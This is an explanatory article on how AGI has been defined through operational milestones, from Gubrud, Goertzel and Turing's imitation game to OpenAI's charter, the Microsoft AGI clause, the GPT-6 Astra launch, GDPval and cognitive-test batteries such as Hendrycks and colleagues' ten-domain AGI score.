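# Defining AGI by milestones: the automated AI researcher and other operational goals

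## What makes AGI hard to define, and what an operational milestone is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that can only play chess. Several AI companies say they aim to build it. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about what such a system would have to do, and have no agreed test for it. Some of them now prefer to use milestones, which are stated capabilities or effects that people should be able to recognise when they arrive, with or without a target date. The best-known current example is OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

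### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he defined it as systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind.

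The people who made the phrase popular did not know Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, and that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. The book defined AGI differently from Gubrud, requiring some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. Goertzel had doubts about every word of the name. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

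Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* gives two accounts of why the term "AGI" spread. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says some researchers felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field, and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with a more limited aim.

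The term AGI began as a book title, and businesses later adopted it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR also lists a test of 100 billion dollars in profit, from a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, so money now depends on how the term is defined. Governments have started to use the term in strategies and policies too, though the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of its definitions.

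### What a definition has to settle

Any definition of AGI has to name the tasks that count, and the charter counts paid work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that economically valuable tasks are only some of all tasks, so a system could meet that bar without being general. METR counts AI as AGI if it automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that run for months. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" framework, which AISafety.info includes in a glossary of rival terms, grades AI by the length of the tasks it can do. A "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person a second, and a "1-month AGI" can develop a new app.

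It is also unclear how many tasks a system must be able to do to count as general. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and separately classified them as narrow or general. As Scientific American points out, they did not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead of two. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, because abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

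A definition of AGI as "human-level" must also specify which humans it means. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people vary so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. In practice, researchers choose one. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems against a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and reporting the percentage of them each system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual, and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such individuals. METR uses experts. The choice can determine whether a system counts as human-level, since one that knows more tax law than the median adult may still be of no use to a tax adviser.

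Ideas of general machine intelligence used to include physical work. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, and a test often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak asks a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Machines kept struggling to handle objects, and Mitchell notes that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *A Definition of AGI* justifies leaving out physical ability by saying that it measures the mind, not the quality of its actuators. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robotics and related work, names "Physical AGI" as the ultimate goal of its field.

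Reliability is easier to overlook. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. One success is therefore weak evidence that a system can do the task reliably, so a definition needs to specify a success rate.

An operational milestone also needs to limit how much help the system can receive. The charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, emphasises task performance over autonomous pursuit of goals. Help can come from software as well as people. A model in a test runs inside a harness, the surrounding software that determines what tools and memory it has. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system together, though they admit this is awkward,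 like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

The choice of definition moves forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who had large language models draft most of their text and then checked it, report that a change of wording within one definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. They also find that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on a definition would settle only part of the argument about AGI.

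### Operational definitions and Turing's game

An operational definition ties a term to the observation or measurement that decides whether it applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its name. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, at which every known gauge failed, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nothing could measure it. In 1927 he argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. His main example was length. People can measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler, but they have to measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light, so strictly speaking these are two concepts. Bridgman allowed them to share a name only if both methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

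Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard strict operationalism as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), and Einstein told Bridgman that a physical theory does not need a separate test for each of its statements. But the warning against using one name for different operations is still useful for AGI. Definitions of AGI variously measure profit, paid work and scores on cognitive tests, and nobody has shown that these measures would give the same result.

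The classic case in AI, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), is older than the term AGI. Turing took up the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its words by common usage, since that would leave the answer to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

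Turing's imitation game replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how often an interrogator misidentifies the players. The players answered in typed messages, so the interrogator could not judge a machine by its looks or voice but could still ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

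The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Turing fixed neither the length of the game nor the number of rounds, and that later writers disagree about the pass mark. Some take the 70 per cent from his forecast, some ask the machine to do better than chance, and others compare it with the man in the original game. Success has therefore been easy to claim. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of its judges and people announced a pass, although the program PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* considers such trials too small to support the claim. A 2025 preprint by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which METR cites, is titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The Open Encyclopedia, whose examples run up to ChatGPT-4, holds that no reported test has kept to Turing's conditions.

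Readers disagree about whether Turing meant the game as a definition. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, calls it "a simple operational definition of intelligence". But Turing said in 1952 that he did not want to define thinking, and he conceded in his paper that a machine might think in a nonhuman way and lose. On that reading, winning is enough to show that a machine thinks, but nothing can be concluded from a loss.

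### Construct validity

Most critics of the game have asked whether winning it really shows thought. Psychologists call this property of a test construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A construct is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) classifies the capabilities of language models as constructs.

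Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that Turing's imitation game tests too little. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The usual reply is that open conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games and some grasp of politics, so a good player would almost certainly be good at other things too.

Ned Block objected to the Turing test by imagining a machine that passes it by looking up every reply in a vast table, yet has no intelligence. Drew McDermott later calculated that for a conversation of fifty exchanges, the number of entries in the table would have more than 22,000 digits, far more entries than the observable universe could hold. Such a table is therefore not a practical worry, but the calculation does not rule out a more compact way of faking intelligence.

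Robert French thought that Turing's imitation game tests for likeness to humans as well as intelligence. People broadly agree that a pen would work better as a weapon than a grand piano would as a wheelbarrow, but a machine without a human upbringing might answer such questions differently, however intelligent it was, and so reveal that it was a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, few interrogators are likely to think of asking such questions.

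Modern AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models, have the same weakness. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

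One remedy is to compare tests with each other. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. A milestone that consists of a single achievement can't be checked this way, so more depends on how the achievement is described beforehand.

### AI research and recursive self-improvement

Several of the newer milestones concern AI research and development, which METR describes as discovering and implementing improvements to AI capabilities. Suppose a team suspects a language model would learn mathematics better if it trained on easy problems first. Someone has to decide whether the question is worth the time and computing power. The team then designs an experiment, choosing the problems, their order, and what to compare the results against. They write the code, prepare the data, start the training run,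 and fix whatever breaks. Then they work out whether the difference in scores is real or noise, and decide whether to try again, give up, or use the idea in the next large model.

"AI does AI research" can mean anything from coding an experiment that a person designed to running the whole research cycle. Some steps in that cycle are much easier to check than others. Faulty code often fails within minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a question was worth asking.

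AI research differs from work such as accountancy because its product may be a better researcher. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. AISafety.info uses "seed AI" for a system with enough programming ability to start the process, and adds that such a system might not qualify as AGI at first. The definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't specify a pace, so each round could come faster than the last, or the process could stall for lack of computing power or good ideas. A model that helps engineers write its successor's code is at most the beginning of the process. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless consider AI's effect on the speed of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They suggest that planners rethink the longer timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research.

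### Six questions for any milestone

Turing's game and the definitions of AGI leave largely the same details unspecified, and six questions can identify them. Turing answered most of these questions in his forecast.

| Question | Turing's 1950 forecast |
|---|---|
| What is done? | Typed conversation on almost any subject, well enough to pass for a person |
| Compared with whom? | The human player, whose age and skill Turing did not specify |
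| With how much human help? | None during the game, by implication |
| How reliably? | The interrogator is right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes; number of games not given |
| Judged by whom? | An "average interrogator" |
| By when? | In about fifty years, so around 2000 |

Who judges a milestone matters most when a company sets its own and stands to gain from announcing that it has been reached. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. A milestone doesn't need a date, but without one, nobody can be shown to have missed it.

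## AGI as economic output: OpenAI's charter, the Microsoft contract and the GPT-6 Astra claim

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the paid work a system can do or the money it can earn. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because employers already decide which work is worth paying for and whether it has been done well.

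The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to judge roughly when a system will meet the charter's definition of AGI, and several words in that definition make this difficult.

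### What the charter's wording leaves open

The charter does not say whether "most" refers to hours, jobs or wages. Suppose the surveyors in a firm spend three days a week writing reports and two days on building sites. A system that writes all the reports does most of the firm's work measured in hours, but it can't do the whole job of any surveyor. Measuring by wages could give another answer, because a few well-paid professions can account for more pay than a much larger number of badly paid ones.

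The charter also doesn't exclude physical work. People pay for cleaning, building and nursing, so a system that can only operate a computer would have to do a very large share of non-physical work to meet the charter's threshold of "most". It is also unclear whether unpaid work counts. Parents looking after their children do the same work that a nursery charges for, but it doesn't appear on any payroll.

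The target can also move. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price usually falls and people turn to work that machines do less well. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people are currently paid to do, tasks stop counting once machines take them over, and the target moves further away. If it means the work of 2018, when the charter appeared, the target is fixed, but a system could reach it while most people still worked, in jobs that hardly existed in 2018.

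"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that drafts a passable contract in one minute beats a solicitor on speed and cost but not on quality. The humans in the comparison could be average workers or the best in their trade. Many workers now use AI, and if the comparison allows this, better models also raise the human score.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the charter's definition into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. "Highly" autonomous presumably allows some direction, but the charter doesn't specify how much, which could range from setting one goal a month to correcting every step. It also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it works alone but a person has to check each result before anyone can use it.

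Because the charter's definition uses the plural "systems", a thousand separate programs, each better than people at one trade, could together meet it by outperforming humans at most work, though none would be general. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI without mentioning work, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might fit that description and still be too unreliable or too expensive to employ.

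### Nilsson's employment test

Thirteen years before the charter, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which settles some of these points. To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do.

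Nilsson's test counts whole jobs, which makes it harder to pass than a list of tasks. A receptionist answers the telephone, but also calms angry visitors and notices when someone has blocked the fire door, so a program that only takes calls would not pass. The test is easier than the charter's definition in another respect, because the program doesn't have to do the job better than people. The result is also a fraction, which can rise from year to year, so nobody has to announce when AGI arrives.

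The employment test clearly covers physical work. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. *Robo Habilis* treats the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen as a special case of the employment test. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, compares several such proposals. It ranks the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

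Nilsson's test is more exact than the charter's definition, but it is incomplete. An unweighted fraction of occupations gives a trade with a few hundred members the same weight as one with millions. Nilsson also wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, so a large set of specialised programs might pass. Employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do, because the law requires a human signature or customers prefer a person. Employment statistics, which only record the jobs machines actually do, may therefore greatly understate the fraction they could do.

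### The word in the Microsoft contract

The charter's definition became a commercial matter in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". The software developer Simon Willison traced what followed through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). By his account, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

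The 36-page contract of 2019 became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the charter's definition but makes it singular, "a highly autonomous system", so a collection of specialised programs would have a weaker claim to meet it.

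A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. Neither company had disclosed the agreement's text when The Information, a technology news site, described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, which Willison quotes at second hand, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to wording much like the charter's, so a system would have had to satisfy both.

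The threshold was the point at which early investors would have received the maximum allowed under OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports a separate but similar figure from court papers. Planning documents from early 2023 show that Microsoft hoped for a return of $92 billion on its early investments of about $13 billion.

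Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it also depends on prices and competitors. A search engine can earn a fortune from advertising without being generally intelligent, and a system that could do any job might earn little if several rivals sold the same thing. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the money, so someone would have had to forecast profits instead of counting them. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and, The Decoder reported, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

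By July 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were in acrimonious negotiations and could not agree on what AGI meant, according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, which summarises press reports. OpenAI's executives reportedly believed they were close to declaring AGI, which would have allowed them to limit Microsoft's access to later technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Neither company was a neutral judge, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

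Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the experts or give their criteria. In a joint statement of February 2026, which Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

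Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same terms on 27 April, and neither announcement contains the word AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
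| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services | OpenAI's programming interface exclusive to Microsoft's Azure until AGI | OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud |

The new payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. Neither announcement says so directly. The clearest confirmation came in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

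The difficulty of defining AGI partly explains why the companies gave up on using it in their contract. They had already tried the charter's wording, reportedly a sum of money, and then a panel. But both companies also gained from the amendment. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud, and a declaration of AGI could no longer cut short the payments to Microsoft. OpenAI's view of AGI had also become a poor fit for a contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* quotes a March 2025 OpenAI post that calls the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Under the October terms, payments would have stopped at that point, so the contract needed to identify it.

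### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the amendment. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

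Someone at the briefing asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival.

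Business Standard points out that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials. Some coverage blurred the distinction between Brockman's opinion and an official claim. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and set the charter's definition beside the claim. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had found Astra met the charter's test.

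OpenAI's published scores do not establish that. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with near-perfect results in advanced mathematics, software exploits and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored lower on office work, with 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating work processes that involve several steps. The second score is more than double the 18.1 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tables compare Astra with other AI models, not with humans as the charter does. Without knowing whether an experienced office worker would score 30 or 95 per cent on AutomationBench, nobody can say whether Astra outperforms one.

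Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He had told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes company principles, published in 2026, that put less weight on a future AGI than the charter did.

Altman's and Brockman's remarks do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can find a word badly defined and still feel that what it vaguely describes has arrived. But other people cannot check a claim made on that basis. Siegler concludes that Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become, and that doing so had no downside. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and after October 2025 it would have gone to the expert panel. By September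 2026, nobody was responsible under the contract for reviewing such a declaration. But the end of the clause also removed one reason to be suspicious of Brockman's remark, which could no longer save OpenAI any money under the revenue share.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Astra AGI, although he had already said in March that AGI had arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. OpenAI trained the model on Nvidia chips, so Huang was not a disinterested judge. The article contrasts his announcement with an essay published with the launch, in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote more guardedly that AI could "simulate facets of human behaviour".

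### What a GDPval score could show

GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, comes closer to the charter's wording than anything the company emphasised at the launch. It consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Graders compare a model's finished work with a human professional's on the same task, and OpenAI reports how often the model wins or ties. According to DevStyler, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 70.9 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 83.0 per cent.

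OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for Astra at launch. Tech Trenches found none in the announcement or the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) calls the omission odd, given how OpenAI defines AGI, but adds that it does not invalidate Astra's other results. A harmless explanation may be that an earlier model already wins or ties on 83 per cent of tasks, which leaves the test limited room to show improvement.

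A published GDPval score would still have been useful, because GDPval covers many kinds of paid work and includes a human comparison, which the launch tables don't give for AutomationBench. Winning or tying on nearly every task would have been good evidence that Astra could match professionals on short, well-specified assignments in the occupations covered. A low score would have been strong evidence against the idea that it outperforms humans at most work.

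A high score, on the other hand, could not show that Astra meets the charter's definition, because the headline figure includes ties and the definition requires outperforming humans. A model with 83 per cent wins or ties might have won outright on 43 per cent of the tasks and tied on 40 per cent. If "most" meant only matching professionals on more than half of the tasks, GPT-5.2 would already have qualified.

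The score is also weak evidence of autonomy, because a person defines the task before the model begins. An average doesn't show how bad the failures are, either. An accountant who produces nine excellent reports and invents the figures in the tenth may be worse to employ than one whose ten reports are all mediocre. A test of professional work also leaves out much of the physical work on Nilsson's slides, such as housekeeping.

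Tech Trenches adds that GDPval scores one-shot tasks rather than a job held over months. A new accountant takes over unfinished work, learns which records are unreliable, and has to correct mistakes that only appear at the end of the year. Testing a system on that would mean giving it the job for a year and comparing its results with those of a person in the same job. Such a test would be much closer to Nilsson's employment test than to any score OpenAI published for Astra.

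## AGI as human cognitive ability: test batteries and learning efficiency

A cognitive-ability definition of AGI compares a system's mental abilities with a person's, without considering what an employer would pay for its work. Researchers who take this approach mostly want to keep the term AGI and use broad measures of it, rather than replace it with a single recognisable achievement. Some test a long list of separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, while others test how quickly a system learns something new.

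### Ten domains from intelligence tests

The most detailed list is in *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the intelligence researcher Kevin McGrew. Under its definition, an AGI must have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so a program that plays chess brilliantly but does nothing else lacks versatility.

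Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For instance, people who can repeat a string of digits backwards also tend to do well on other tasks that involve holding information in mind, so psychologists infer that the tasks share an underlying ability, working memory. CHC theory combines more than a century of such studies into a hierarchy in which broad abilities like working memory each cover many narrow ones. Since around 2000, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed it, some only implicitly.

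The paper adapts the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score". A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

| Domain | What a tester might ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | A paragraph on the benefits of exercise | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | A problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
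| On-the-spot reasoning | A travel plan that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | A list of numbers, extended and then reversed | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | The plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Many uses for a pencil; no invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | The shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | A rhythm, repeated correctly | 0 | 6 |
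| Speed | As many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain consists of narrow abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and working out what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 earned half the points for induction, none for adaptation, and full points for the rest, for a total of seven out of ten. A typical test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule that they must infer from being told whether each choice was right or wrong.

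In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave the scores of 27 and 57 per cent. These are for two older models and do not measure GPT-6 Astra or its competitors. In October 2025 *A Definition of AGI* described a score of 100 per cent as unlikely within a year, because developers would first have to solve several hard problems, including models' tendency to invent facts and their inability to keep learning.

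The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Developers often train models on material that closely resembles a well-known test, which is harder when the questions can change. But two graders can reach different totals for the same model. The definition allows for this and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, which would be a weak safeguard if the grader were also the company selling the model.

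### What the average hides

Suppose one system gets full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage, while another gets nine out of ten in every domain. Both have an AGI score of 90 per cent. As an office assistant, the first would have to learn the filing system again every morning, while the second would remember it but make occasional mistakes in every kind of task.

*A Definition of AGI* warns about the first of these cases, compares it to amnesia, and recommends publishing a system's scores in all ten domains along with the total. GPT-5 is a real example, since its total score of 57 per cent includes a zero for memory storage.

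The total also depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 74 per cent. *A Definition of AGI* uses equal weights to give priority to breadth, and acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable.

The averaged score soon drew responses, such as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). A simple way to penalise gaps is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten domain scores multiplied together. The forgetful assistant would then score zero and the reliable one 90 per cent. However, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also score zero, which would hide the large improvement between them. A single number can't show both a system's overall ability and which abilities it lacks entirely.

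Memory is also the domain where it is hardest to say what counts as part of the system being tested. Developers often compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very long text to read, such as all the code in a project, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as memory. One could object that an assistant who keeps good notes is as useful as one who remembers. Their reply is that rereading everything is slow and expensive, and stops working when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. That described the systems of 2025 reasonably well, but it is a claim about engineering that better note-keeping could make out of date.

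### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists developed CHC theory from differences between people, and tests based on it may not measure the same abilities in a machine. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the psychological research on it. Psychologists define general intelligence, or *g*, as a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Because of this tendency, a short test can reveal a lot about a person.

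GPT-4's results depart far from that pattern. It got full marks for writing a clear paragraph and none for working out which letter was missing from a word, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so spelling can be difficult for them even when they write well.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the objection in technical terms. Psychologists standardise a test by fixing its instructions and scoring so that other testers can repeat it. According to the paper, standardisation alone does not establish that the test has construct validity for machines, or that a given score indicates the same level of ability in machines as in people (measurement invariance). Reciting thirty digits in order would show that a person had a remarkable memory, but a language model may still have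 the digits in its input, which would make the same performance closer to copying.

The paper finds an advantage in CHC theory because supporters of the definition did not invent the list of domains and cannot revise it to suit themselves, as a company can with its own charter. They still have to decide how to adapt each test, what a system may use as memory, and how to combine the results.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting with human tests because people are the only known example of general intelligence. They prefer tests of narrow abilities because a system might pass a broader test by using a strength to cover for a weakness. They also suggest rephrasing the questions to guard against memorised answers. These are good reasons to try human tests on machines, but they don't show that a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

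The paper cites evidence from Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024) that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in their initial training. Machine abilities therefore seem to rise together to some extent, as human ones do. But this may only be because larger models are better at most things, which would not show that their abilities form the same ten groups as people's. It would be more useful to know whether a model's memory score, for example, predicts its success at real tasks that depend on memory.

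### "Recursive AI" as a separate category

*A Definition of AGI* also names several kinds of powerful AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Recursive AI", which can carry out the entire AI research and development cycle and create much more advanced systems without human input. Another is "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

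These categories separate ideas that other definitions combine. Replacement AI is close to the economic definitions of AGI, and Recursive AI is close to the most ambitious versions of the automated AI researcher. Recursive AI could in principle run its own experiments and build its successor while still failing the tests of hearing or visual reasoning that count towards AGI. A system could also match a well-educated adult in all ten domains and lack the skills to work in an AI laboratory, since most well-educated adults lack them too.

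The paper leaves open whether AGI or an automated AI researcher would come first. Whether a system could do all of AI research without being general is a separate question, but under the paper's definitions, an automated AI researcher is not automatically AGI.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses grades instead of a list of abilities, which allows for gradual progress. The grades compare a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The levels apply separately to narrow and general systems, so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow, while a chatbot can be general but only "emerging".

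The levels came without a set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues addressed this gap in a framework dated March 2026, which lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as noticing that it isn't sure of an answer. Executive functions include planning and suppressing an unhelpful impulse. The last two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the others.

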